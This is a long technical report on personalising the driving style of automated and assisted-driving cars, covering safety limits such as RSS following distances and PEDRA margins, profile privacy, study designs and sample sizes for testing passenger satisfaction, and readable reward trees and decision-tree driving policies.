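According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU countries may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve the system that Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. Approval could affect every carmaker because, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains, the European Commission would then have to propose changes to Regulation 171.

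### Building limits into the policy

A weighted sum of rewards cannot enforce a fixed limit, as the example of Zoey, the carsick simulated passenger, showed. Engineers can instead impose hard constraints on the planner, as Theiner and colleagues did. These constraints hold whatever the style weights are, but only for the traffic the car predicts. If a cyclist swerves unexpectedly, a plan that met every constraint can still end in a collision.

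An end-to-end policy can achieve something similar by generating several trajectories, discarding those that fail a safety check and choosing among the rest according to the passenger's preferred style. The style setting therefore cannot make the car follow a trajectory that the check rejected. The method depends on the check being right and on at least one trajectory passing, so the car also needs an emergency manoeuvre for when none does.

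The check often includes a minimum time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives four seconds. But if two cars travel 10 metres apart, both at 90 km/h, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. The car behind would pass any threshold, although it would cover those 10 metres in 0.4 seconds if the car ahead stopped instantly. A passenger who likes short following distances could therefore get dangerously short ones.

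Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas published in 2017, closes this gap by asking what would happen if the car ahead braked hard. The minimum following distance is:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_front² / (2·b_front)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, v_front is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time of the car behind, which may accelerate at up to a before it reacts. It then brakes at b_own or more, while the car ahead brakes at b_front or less. If both cars travel at 90 km/h, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b_own at 4 m/s² and b_front at 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 58 metres. Raising b_own to 6 m/s² reduces the distance to 30 metres.

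Both distances prevent a collision with the car ahead if the assumptions hold. The shorter one assumes harder braking, which may not be possible on a wet road. A "sporty" setting could therefore satisfy the formula just by assuming that the car can brake harder.

A cap on a car's speed also depends on correct information about the speed limit. Tesla's cars work out the limit from cameras and maps, and either can be wrong. The European Union's rules for intelligent speed assistance, a system that helps drivers keep to the limit, do not require it to interpret limits better than an average human driver.

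### A fallback for bad feedback

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) addresses the danger that the person giving feedback is tired, distracted or a poor driver. Its method, PE-RLHF, trains a policy with a human mentor who can intervene. A conventional traffic model, which engineers can inspect, also proposes actions. When the two actions differ, the algorithm estimates the long-run value of each and carries out the one with the higher estimate. It combines estimates from several networks to reduce errors.

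The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to perform at least as well as the traffic model on average, even with bad feedback. This does not rule out collisions. If the traffic model sometimes crashes, the learned policy may crash too. The guarantee also depends on the value estimates, because an algorithm that overestimates the value of a reckless action will choose it.

Huang and colleagues also review simpler safeguards that replace a policy's action with a conventional one whenever it seems dangerous. These can be too conservative for practical driving. In a personalised car, an overly conservative safeguard would often override the style the passenger asked for.

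### Personal safety margins

In *PEDRA*, Tian and Shi personalise the limit itself. Their system learns from 5 to 15 minutes of someone's driving how much space that person keeps in front, behind and on each side. These four margins grow when the system detects danger. The minimum margin is the RSS distance in front, one metre behind, and the greater of 0.8 metres and a quarter of the lane width on each side. Unlike a user embedding, the margins are distances in metres that an engineer can read and override.

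When another vehicle enters a margin, the system mixes the planner's command with a more cautious one:

command = (1 − λ) · planner's command + λ · cautious command

The value of λ rises from 0 to 1 as the threat increases. If the planner's command is to accelerate at 1 m/s², the cautious command is to brake at 4 m/s², and λ is 0.3, the car brakes at 0.5 m/s². A separate rule triggers emergency braking when the time to collision becomes too short.

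Tian and Shi added the margins to Transfuser++, an end-to-end policy, and tested three profiles based on recordings of human drivers with high, moderate and low risk tolerance. They ran all 220 Bench2Drive routes and also reported results for 44 hard ones, on which the unmodified policy had repeatedly crashed. For comparison, they used Driver2Vec, which represents a driver with an embedding and has no safety margins.

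| Version | Collisions per route, all routes | Frames that broke RSS, all routes | Collision rate, hard routes | Frames that broke RSS, hard routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 0.38 | 22.9% | – | – |
| Driver2Vec | 0.35 | 14.7% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| High risk tolerance | 0.32 | 15.5% | 85.3% | 30.3% |
| Moderate risk tolerance | 0.27 | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.0% |
| Low risk tolerance | 0.26 | 3.1% | 53.0% | 7.3% |

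On the hard routes, the risk-tolerant car broke the RSS rules in nearly a third of all frames, although the paper describes the margins as maintaining formal safety guarantees. The minimum guarantees only that the car aims for at least the RSS distance. Whether it keeps that distance depends on the planner, the mixing formula and the other traffic. On these routes, the risk-tolerant profile also had a higher collision rate than Driver2Vec, though slightly fewer collisions per route.

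Across all routes, every profile had fewer collisions than the unmodified policy, so personalisation need not make a car more dangerous than its standard version. But the risk-tolerant car had 23% more collisions than the most cautious one, even though both had the same minimum margins. The routes were simulated and designed to provoke accidents, and each profile was based on a single dataset, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on real roads.

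### Comfort setting or risk to others?

Supporters of adjustable driving styles see them as a matter of comfort that the driver controls. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports that Tesla defends Speed Offset by saying the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Electrek's writer adds that nobody wants a car to do exactly 50 while the surrounding traffic does 60. People already choose how fast to drive, and if the car doesn't keep up with traffic, its owner may get annoyed and switch the system off.

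RDW also reports some reassuring data in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. This distance is too short to tell us much about deaths. If ordinary drivers caused five deaths per billion kilometres, we would expect about 0.1 deaths over 24 million. Drivers also choose when to use the system, which could bias comparisons with manual driving, as Tesla acknowledges on its *Article 39* safety page. RDW cannot publish some of its evidence because it is commercially sensitive.

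Critics object that people outside the car bear much of the risk without having chosen it. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* that, in a Belgian road-safety group's test around Brussels, FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally.

Small increases in speed can greatly increase the danger to a pedestrian. Suppose a child steps out 14 metres ahead of a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car stops just short of the child. At 33 km/h, it hits the child at about 15 km/h. At 45 km/h, it has hardly begun to brake when it hits the child at about 42 km/h.

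The driver's legal responsibility does not change this calculation, because it makes a crash less likely only if the driver can intervene in time. NHTSA's investigation is partly about whether FSD's sudden manoeuvres leave drivers enough time. Drivers also need to know what the car is about to do, which is harder if it drives at a learned speed that differs from the displayed setting, as in the Porsche study.

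A car can follow closely or merge into a small gap without speeding, so obeying the speed limit would not settle the dispute either. In simulation, an aggressive instruction lowered the success rate of *Drive My Way*. Merging into a small gap is a particular problem because it forces a short following distance on the driver behind. PEDRA's minimum rear margin is one metre, which a car at 90 km/h covers in 0.04 seconds. The system can enlarge this margin when it detects danger, but the minimum alone gives the driver behind almost no protection.

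It makes sense to treat the parts of a driving style separately. Passengers could freely choose gentler cornering, earlier braking or a longer wait at junctions, since the delay mostly affects them. Speed, following distance and the gaps the car accepts when merging need limits that protect other people, and passengers should be able to adjust these only within those limits.

### Private profiles and shared cars

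A learned profile can reveal much more about a person than a saved choice of Chill or Hurry. The Porsche system's speed profiles are tied to particular roads, so they would show where someone regularly drives. *Drive My Way* needs a questionnaire about the driver, and Cui and colleagues' on-board model keeps a record of past requests. After a crash, the other driver's lawyer might want to use a recorded request to hurry as evidence.

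Removing names from driving data may not make it anonymous. Researchers developed Driver2Vec to identify people from short stretches of driving, and Tian and Shi note that speed, following distance and steering reflect stable individual habits. A profile detailed enough to imitate someone's driving may also be detailed enough to identify them. Storing profiles in the car limits who can see them, but a robotaxi passenger gets a different car each time, so the company would have to store the profile centrally or let passengers carry it on their phones.

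The personalisation methods described so far fit the car to one person at a time, which is a problem when people share a ride. Tesla links the speed profile to the driver, so passengers have no setting of their own. Averaging everyone's preferences could fail badly if one passenger is in a hurry and another gets carsick, because a moderately fast ride may still make the second person ill.

With margins like PEDRA's, the car could instead use the larger of the two passengers' preferred distances for each margin. If one passenger wants 30 metres in front and 1.0 metre at the side, and another wants 20 and 1.4, the car would keep 30 and 1.4. Neither would get less space than they wanted, but the combined style would be more cautious than either passenger's own, and in dense traffic the car might wait a long time for a gap that both would accept.

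## What evidence would show that a policy fits its passenger?

Researchers have called policies personalised based on any of four findings: the driving varies with a setting, it resembles a particular person's driving, a model predicts that person's choices, or the person is more satisfied with the ride. Only the last shows directly that a policy fits its passenger, because the first three could all be true and the passenger might still prefer the standard version.

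### Four claims and how to measure them

| Claim | Suitable measure | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The driving varies | Speed, acceleration and following distance under each setting | The passenger may like none of the versions |
| It resembles this person's driving | Similarity to that person's recordings, compared with other people's | The person may want a different style as a passenger |
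| The model predicts this person's choices | Accuracy on new pairs of drives, compared with a model of someone else | The car may be unable to drive in the way the person would choose |
| This person is more satisfied | That person's blind choices and ratings after riding | The car may simply drive better for everyone |

Variation between driving styles is the easiest to show. *PersonaDrive* (2026) describes a VLA model that looks up examples of human driving in a separate database for each style. Its average speed was 19.8% higher and its acceleration 24.9% higher under the aggressive instruction than under the conservative one. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* reports a similar result from nine simulated drives, in which aggressive lane changes were quicker and had more sideways acceleration. These measurements show that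 both systems respond to the style setting, but they involve no passenger.

A score for how closely a policy's driving resembles the passenger's means little without a baseline. Dong and colleagues provided one by measuring how similar a person's drives are to each other and to other people's drives. Even a perfect copy of the passenger's driving would not show that the passenger is satisfied.

Accuracy in predicting a passenger's choices can also mislead, because people agree about many of them. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of drives, and everyone makes the same choice in 70 of them but people split evenly on the other 30. A model based only on what most people like will get the 70 right and about half of the rest, so it will be about 85% accurate without any information about the individual. Liu, Wang and colleagues dealt with this in their lane-change experiment by also testing networks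 trained on other people's answers.

Simulated passengers make prediction even easier. Mo and colleagues assume that a passenger prefers the drive with the higher average mood score. Their simulated passengers follow this rule by definition, but a real passenger might remember a frightening merge better than twenty calm minutes.

Fewer takeovers are an encouraging sign, but researchers still have to ask passengers whether they are satisfied. A passenger may have stopped correcting the car because it never seemed to help. *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026) tested the relationship between takeovers and satisfaction with data from the Porsche simulator experiment. People who intervened less tended to be more satisfied, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.096 for general satisfaction and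 0.060 for satisfaction with the speed profile). A smaller study of 17 drivers on real roads had found a significant relationship.

### A fair comparison

A sound test would give each participant three versions of the car: one with their own profile, one with another participant's profile, and one with a good policy that is the same for everyone. Comparing the participant's own profile with the standard policy shows whether personalisation is worth having, while comparing it with the other participant's profile shows whether the benefit comes from matching the profile to the person.

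Without the second comparison, a general improvement can look like personalisation. In Dong's study, most people preferred the personalised policy, but it also had a better driving score. If they had liked a stranger's version just as much, better driving would have been the more likely reason for their preference. Researchers should pick the stranger's profile at random. If they always picked the least similar person, participants could easily prefer their own version even if it captured only a broad driving style.

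The standard policy used for comparison has to be good, because almost any policy can beat a poor one. *Designing The Drive* (2025) summarises a simulator study in which comfort averaged 4.6 in a standard automated car and 5 in a personalised one, against a baseline of 3.63. It reports no difference between the two automated cars. A comparison with the baseline alone would have made personalisation look successful.

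The same question applies to the Porsche experiment by Schwager and colleagues. If most of the 43 participants just wanted to go a little faster than the standard system, a single speed profile averaged over all of them might have pleased them nearly as much as their own profiles.

All three versions must drive through the same scenes with the same traffic, so that chance differences between drives don't affect the result. Simulators make this possible. *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 24 people drove a simulated route and then rated several automated driving styles in real time, including a replay of their own drive.

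Participants should compare the versions in pairs, without knowing which is which. Equal numbers of people should get each of the six possible orders of the three versions. Hiding the differences is difficult when a car learns from corrections. The Porsche participants did not know how the two systems differed, but many worked out how the adaptive one operated while driving it. A version trained on somebody else's corrections would also help hide which version is the participant's own, because both would depart from the standard speeds.

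The policy should be tested on new routes, since it may otherwise succeed by repeating what it learned on familiar ones. The Porsche system is meant to remember particular roads, so a fair test for it is the same road on another day. Testing should start in closed-loop simulation and then move to real roads, because an open-loop test gives the passenger no ride to judge.

### What twelve drives can show

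Each alignment score in *Drive My Way* seems to come from only 12 drives, so the scores are imprecise. For a score of 0.92, or 11 drives in the right cluster, the exact 95% interval is about 0.62 to 0.998, so the policy's true rate could be anywhere from mediocre to almost perfect. For a score of 0.83, or 10 drives, the interval is about 0.52 to 0.98. The difference between the score of 0.92 for drivers seen in training and 0.83 for new drivers is therefore a single drive.

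These intervals assume that the drives are independent, which they are not. One policy drove all 12 with the same profile, on three routes for each of four types of scenario. If a policy merges like its driver on one route, it will probably do so on the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between routes of the same type, the calculation would be:

effective number of drives = 12 / (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5) = 6

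Twelve drives would then carry about as much information as six independent ones, and the intervals would be wider.

The meaning of the score also depends on the number of clusters, which *Drive My Way* does not state. With two equally large clusters, random guessing would be right half the time, just below the lower end of the interval for 10 out of 12. The same score would be much more impressive with five, where guessing would be right only a fifth of the time. Either way, a high score shows only that the policy matches the right group of drivers.

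The results are firmer for the group than for any one driver. Over the ten drivers in the paper's supplement, the scores correspond to 102 of 120 drives (85%) in the right cluster, with an interval of about 78% to 92% when each driver is treated as one observation. For the four drivers tested with both methods, 42 of 48 drives fell in the right cluster with the user embedding and 19 with style weights, a gap too large to be explained by a few lucky drives. The user embedding does seem to carry information about the type of driver, though part of the gap may come from the different driving networks behind the two methods.

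### How many passengers a test needs

The size of a test depends on how large an improvement it should detect. Researchers often express this as a standardised effect, which is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. In an experiment where everyone tries both systems, it follows from the t statistic and the number of people:

d = t / √n = 4.60 / √43 ≈ 0.70

In the Porsche experiment, general satisfaction improved by an average of 0.58 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.83. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.33 to 0.83 points. The effect is substantial, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

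A comparison with a good standard policy, or with another person's profile, would probably show a smaller one. For a paired test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 2

| Standardised effect | Improvement, if the spread is as in the Porsche experiment | People needed |
|---|---|---|
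| 0.70 | 0.58 points | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 points | 34 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 points | About 90 |

The Porsche experiment was therefore more than large enough for the effect it found. If the true effect had been 0.30, a study of 43 people would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Ninety people is a convenient number because it puts 15 in each of the six orders.

Blind-choice tests need similar numbers of people. If 65% of people prefer their own profile to a stranger's, a test with one choice per person needs about 85 people to show that the share is above half. If the true share is 60%, it needs nearly 200. Collecting several choices from each person would help, but ten choices from one person provide less evidence than one choice from each of ten people.

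The participants also have to resemble the eventual users. All 43 people in the Porsche experiment worked for the company and regularly used driver assistance. Two others withdrew because they felt unwell in the simulator. Robotaxi passengers include people who have never used driver assistance and people who easily get carsick.

### People who end up worse off

Ratings can improve on average even if many people like the personalised car less. If improvements follow a bell curve, a standardised effect of 0.30 means that about 62% of people rate the personalised car higher and 38% rate it lower. With an effect of 0.70, about 24% would rate it lower. In the Porsche experiment, six of the 43 participants (14%, with an exact confidence interval of about 5% to 28%) rated it lower for general satisfaction.

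Some of these people may not have been worse off, since the same person can rate the same ride differently on two occasions. Repeated choices help separate a real dislike from noise. Suppose each person makes eight blind comparisons between their own profile and the standard policy, in different scenes. Someone with no preference has a 3.5% chance of choosing the standard policy at least seven times. If none of 90 participants had a preference, we would expect about three to do this, so finding ten would suggest that personalisation had harmed some of them.

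Reporting these people separately would show a carmaker that they exist, so it could offer them the standard policy. The carmaker should also check whether they have something in common, such as motion sickness or an unusual way of making corrections.

The ratings must come from the person the profile describes. Evaluators like those in *Drive My Way* can judge resemblance, but someone watching a clip doesn't feel the braking or face the consequences of arriving late.

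### Safety within a stated margin

A personalised policy should also be about as safe as the standard one. Researchers should decide before testing how much extra risk they would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval for the extra risk lies below that limit. Finding no significant difference in crashes is not enough, because a small test will rarely detect a real difference.

*Drive My Way* reports a success rate on Bench2Drive that was 3.6 percentage points lower with the aggressive instruction than with the neutral one. If we treat the benchmark's 220 routes as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 12. The test therefore does not establish that the aggressive style is worse, but it does not rule out a serious loss either.

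A convincing test needs many more routes. Suppose the standard policy crashes on 5% of routes and the margin is two percentage points. If the two policies are equally safe, researchers need about 1,860 routes per policy for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin. Running both policies on the same routes reduces this number somewhat. Researchers can't make up for having too few routes by repeating them thousands of times, because the results would apply only to those routes.

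The choice of measure can also hide a decline in performance. The driving score of Dong's personalised policies rose on the researchers' own routes, but their success rate fell slightly, from 98.9% to 98.4%. In *PersonaDrive*, the driving scores for the three styles stayed within 2.4% of each other. But a car can offset an extra infraction in this score by finishing more of its routes, so a safety test should count collisions separately.

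Crashes on real roads are too rare to measure in a test with 90 passengers. After N kilometres without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N crashes per kilometre. Showing that the rate is below one crash per million kilometres would therefore take about three million kilometres without a crash. Smaller road tests have to use hard braking, short following distances and interventions by a safety driver, which are less direct evidence of danger.

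### Learning effects and novelty

Everyone in the Porsche experiment rated the standard system first. Schwager argues that practice probably had a limited effect, because the task was simple and people had completed five drives before their first rating and only three more before their second. He adds that a real customer would also encounter the systems in this order. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show how large the effect of practice was.

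A different design could measure it without reversing the order. After driving the standard system, participants would try two adaptive versions in random order, one trained on their own corrections and one on a stranger's. Each version would come first for half the participants, so practice would favour neither. Giving each person only one of the two would also work, but detecting an effect of 0.30 would require about 175 people per group.

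Novelty affects behaviour as well as ratings. With both Porsche systems, people intervened slightly less on their first drive than on their second, and some said they had wanted to watch the car before correcting it. Researchers who test only a single drive could mistake this curiosity for approval.

Only a follow-up after several weeks can show whether satisfaction lasts. Most learning methods assume that it will. Mo and colleagues, for example, treat each passenger's preferences as fixed throughout learning. But passengers may come to trust the car and want it to go faster, or may tire of a style that seemed exciting at first. A study could randomly assign either the personal profile or the standard policy each week, without telling the owner which is active, and ask for a rating every Friday. The results should include people who switch the system off, since they may be the least satisfied.

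### Tests in real cars

Testing a system in a real car does not by itself show that it satisfies the passenger. *Real-Time Personalized Car-Following Control With Online Parameter Adaptation* (Oak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns how much distance a driver likes to keep. Whenever the driver corrects the gap, the system adjusts two numbers, one for the car's speed and one for how fast it is closing on the vehicle ahead. Tests in a vehicle confirmed that the method runs fast enough on the car's own computer, but the reported fall in driver interventions came from a simulation with a computer model as the driver.

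Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 144 passengers in automated vehicles in ordinary traffic. They found that breathing, camera and voice measurements were reliable and practical for tracking how passengers felt during a ride, and they developed an app for passengers to rate the ride as it happened. They did not test personalised driving, but such a test could use the same methods.

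The road experiment by Cui and colleagues in 2024 comes closer to a full test. Seven people aged 23 to 30 rode in the Lexus on a test track, where it accelerated behind another car, overtook it and turned at an intersection. For each instruction they gave, they made one trip with the language model adjusting the controls and one with the standard settings, without being told which was which. They rated the personalised trips significantly higher on several measures, including how well the driving matched what they wanted.

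Replacing the standard settings with the language model cut takeover rates from 19.44% to 5.56% for direct instructions, from 12.12% to 6.06% for moderately direct ones and from 36.11% to 8.33% for indirect ones. These percentages match falls from 7 takeovers to 2 in 36 trips, from 4 to 2 in 33 trips and from 13 to 3 in 36 trips. Seven people giving five instructions in each of three scenarios would produce the same total of 105 trips per system. The often-quoted 76.9% reduction is the fall from 13 takeovers to 3 for indirect instructions.

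Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion. If all seven had fewer takeovers with the language model, a simple sign test would give p = 0.016, but a single exception would raise it to 0.125. The blinding was also imperfect. The standard settings did not respond to instructions, so someone who asked the car to hurry could guess which system was in use from whether it did. In a separate set of lane-change runs, the average time to collision was 2.15 seconds with the language model and 2.44 with the standard settings. Cui and colleagues did not set a margin for judging whether that difference is acceptable, so safety is also an open question.

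A system can also follow instructions without knowing a passenger's preferences. This one personalises its driving by remembering each person's earlier requests, and the researchers tested that memory with three people. The percentages correspond to 3 takeovers in 45 trips with the memory, 11 without it and 20 with the standard settings. The memory seems to have helped, but past requests might make the model better at interpreting instructions from anyone. Further trips with the three participants' memories swapped would have shown whether it mattered whose requests the model used.

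## Can the reward or the policy be written in a form people can read?

Engineers can build a driving system's reward or policy from named measurements and rules instead of trying to explain a neural network afterwards. A readable reward is easier to build, but the policy trained on it is usually still a neural network.

### Weighted sums

The simplest readable reward is a weighted sum of named features, such as the rewards estimated from passengers' comparisons. It shows how much each feature contributes to a choice. In the earlier example, trajectory B took six seconds longer than A but braked half as hard. With the gentle passenger's weights, B loses 0.6 points for the extra time but gains 1.5 for the softer braking, so the braking makes it win by 0.9 points.

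The weights are easy to misread because they depend on the units used. The brisk passenger's weights were 0.2 for time and 0.4 for braking, but this does not mean that braking matters twice as much. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds would change its weight from 0.2 to 12 without changing the driving.

Unlike a weighted sum, a reward tree can express a threshold. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the current situation, such as whether the car ahead is at least two seconds away. Each outcome, called a leaf, has its own reward. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) presents these trees as a compromise between weighted sums, which can express too little, and neural networks, which are too complex to read.

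### Growing a reward tree from comparisons

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) grow a tree from people's choices between trajectories. Suppose a passenger has compared four ten-second clips of one car following another.

1. The computer gives each clip a score that fits the passenger's choices.
2. It spreads the score evenly over the clip, because the passenger did not say which seconds mattered.
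3. It tries splitting the seconds into two groups by every available measurement and threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the scores within each group most alike. It then splits the groups again in the same way.
4. It removes the splits one by one and keeps the tree that best predicts the choices, after a penalty for each leaf.

| Clip | Score | Seconds with a gap of 2 s or more | Seconds with a shorter gap, below 30 km/h | Seconds with a shorter gap, at 30 km/h or more |
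|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Without any split, every second gets the average reward of zero, and the total squared error is 27.2. Splitting at a two-second gap reduces the error to 8.7, and splitting the shorter gaps by speed reduces it to 6.7. The finished tree has three leaves:

- If the gap is at least 2 seconds, the reward is 0.68 per second.
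- If the gap is shorter and the car is below 30 km/h, the reward is −0.20.
- If the gap is shorter and the car is faster, the reward is −0.89.

The passenger can read from this that the computer has inferred that they dislike close following, but mind it less in slow traffic. If that is wrong, they can say so before anyone trains a policy.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simple simulated tasks, with about 600 comparisons for each, or roughly an hour of a person's time. They first had a program answer the comparisons using each task's original reward. Agents trained on the resulting trees matched an agent trained on the original reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. When they instead pooled answers from 62 people, the method worked in only two of the four tasks.

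In one failure, a small simulated car that had to drive to a goal sometimes reached it but at other times just drove straight ahead. The cause was visible in the tree, whose first two tests sensibly rewarded being near the goal, but whose later tests penalised leaving a narrow corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car had always started facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. Because the method spreads each score evenly, it had rewarded staying in the corridor as well as reaching the goal.

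In a separate experiment, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning to land a spacecraft. The first tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised fast descent, and the landings became softer. This is closer to personalisation than pooling 62 people's answers, but the person was judging whether the agent did the task well, not expressing a personal style.

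*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* points out that with an opaque reward, engineers may have to train the whole policy before they discover such mistakes. But a readable reward doesn't show how the policy will obtain it. With the three-leaf tree above, a car could keep a two-second gap by braking, changing lane or falling far behind. Bewley and Lecue partly address this with a "report card" that lists the leaves a drive passed through and the reward it collected in each. The card shows the reward for the policy's actions, but not which inputs led to them.

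### Turning the policy into a tree

Engineers can make the policy itself readable by distilling a trained network into a decision tree that imitates it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method called DAgger, which first fits a tree to recordings of what the network does in many situations. DAgger then runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and refits the tree with these examples added. Without the added examples, a small mistake could lead the tree into situations that the network never encountered, where the tree would make further mistakes.

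A tree distilled from a network only approximates it, so explanations based on the tree can be wrong about the network. If the tree drives the car instead, its tests are the real reasons for the car's actions, but the car may drive worse. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. Each test compares one measurement with a threshold, and each leaf contains a short formula for steering or acceleration. The researchers can limit how many measurements the formula uses.

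A longer study of these trees, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), reports the following rewards for keeping a simulated car in a curving lane:

| Policy | Average reward | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 478.2 | 69,377 |
| Tree distilled from it with DAgger | 395.2 | 46 |
| Directly trained tree, one measurement per formula | 437.6 | 93 |
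| Directly trained tree, two measurements per formula | 458.5 | 125 |
| Directly trained tree, all 12 measurements per formula | 476.6 | 253 |

Distillation reduced the reward by 17%. Direct training reduced it by 8% when each formula used one measurement and by almost nothing when each used all 12, but 16 leaves with 12-part formulas are hard to read. Converting a policy after training can make it perform far worse. An older type of tree that makes gradual rather than yes-or-no decisions scored 464.7, but its score fell to −43,526 when the researchers converted it into an ordinary tree.

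A readable policy can drive as well as a neural network. In a simulation of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, a tree with four leaves and two measurements per formula had no collisions and no unsafe lane changes in ten runs. The largest network had one collision and three unsafe lane changes, though a smaller network did as well as the tree. But a four-leaf tree with only one measurement per formula made 30 unsafe lane changes. The simulator gave every policy exact distances and speeds, so none had to interpret camera images.

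Trees for harder tasks can be very large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with 15 levels had about 1,800 tests each. A crash investigator could still follow one decision through such a tree, since it involves at most 15 tests, but an engineer who wanted to know how the policy generally behaves near cyclists would have to read hundreds of branches.

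Limiting a tree's size can lower its performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) capped its trees at a size of 1,024. On a simulated running robot, the tree's reward was 44% below that of the network it imitated, although the tree did better than its network on one version of a lunar landing task. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) also found that distilled trees outperformed their network, and suggests that this was partly because the network had not finished training and still chose some actions at random. Comparing a readable policy with a weak network can therefore make the policy look better than it is.

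### Asking people which tree they prefer

Several decision trees may perform about equally well, but people may find some easier to use than others. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PASTEL, which it describes as the first algorithm to use preference feedback while training interpretable policies. PASTEL models a user's preference as a weighted sum of four features of a tree: its reward, its depth, its number of leaves and whether it uses a particular measurement or action.

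PASTEL starts with trees of different depths distilled from a trained network. It discards any tree that another one beats on every feature, because a choice between those two would reveal nothing about the user's priorities. It then asks the user to choose between two of the remaining trees and updates three estimates of the weights. For each estimate, an evolutionary algorithm creates new trees by swapping branches between good ones and making random changes. The next question can include these new trees.

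Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on balancing a pole on a cart and on PotholeWorld, a simple driving game in which the agent chooses among three lanes to avoid potholes. A program answered the questions instead of people, using 35 sets of preferences for each task. The chosen trees scored 0.977 for agreement with the simulated preferences after 40 questions in PotholeWorld, and 0.987 after 20 questions in the pole task. A score of 1 is the best that PASTEL's own evolutionary algorithm could find when given the preferences, so better trees may exist. PASTEL did better than both a method that considers only reward and one that keeps the winner of each comparison.

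Mixing questions with the creation of new trees mattered in PotholeWorld. The score fell to 0.716 when the researchers asked all the questions before creating any new trees. Choosing the questions at random gave 0.971, almost as good as choosing them carefully. Milani and colleagues also report that PASTEL copes well with inconsistent answers, but that test is hard to interpret because, in their formula, the settings labelled as harder make the simulated user more consistent.

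These preferences mostly concern the form of the policy, not how the ride feels. Reward is only one of the four features, so someone who strongly prefers short trees could get a policy that hits more potholes. In a real car, engineers would have to set a minimum safety standard first and let people choose only among trees that meet it.

### Rules a passenger can inspect

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) stores a person's preferences as individual rules. It divides the area around the car into a grid of five rows and three columns and gives each cell a risk level from 0 to 3. In personalisation mode, it shows the driver this grid, more precise risk values for each direction and the action it proposes. If the driver asks it to accelerate instead, it can store a rule such as "if front risk < 0.6, then Accelerate". It uses these rules only when the risk in front and behind is below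 0.75.

Chen and colleagues tested the system in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, where it made one decision per second. After one session with 20 steps of feedback, its "Sporty" version averaged 70 km/h, compared with 61 km/h for the standard version. The share of runs without a collision fell from 100% to 80%. The risk threshold was meant to keep personal preferences from affecting safety, but a rule that makes the car accelerate when risk is low can lead it into a high-risk situation.

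The system also did well on 53 dangerous lane changes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Experts judged its proposed action safer than the human driver's in 45 cases and less safe in three. However, the researchers had selected these cases because the human's lane change left too little time to the car behind, so many alternatives would have looked safer. The system made only one decision in each case and did not have to handle the situation that followed. The test also did not use the personal rules.

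A passenger could in principle delete a stored rule they disliked, which is impossible with a user embedding. But the rules don't fully describe the policy, because a language model makes many of the other decisions. The numbers in the rules are also harder to interpret than they look. A front risk of 0.6 means that the computed danger zones of two vehicles overlap by 60% of a reference area, and few passengers could judge whether the car should stop accelerating at that point. The tests measured how the car drove, but not whether people understood their own rules.

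### Do named features make personalisation easier?

Named features let the car ask for a reason as well as a choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, people chose between two trajectories and then said which feature was most responsible for their choice. The method assumes that they are more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and differs greatly between the trajectories:

P(feature f) = exp(β · w_f · |difference in f|) / (sum of the same term over all features)

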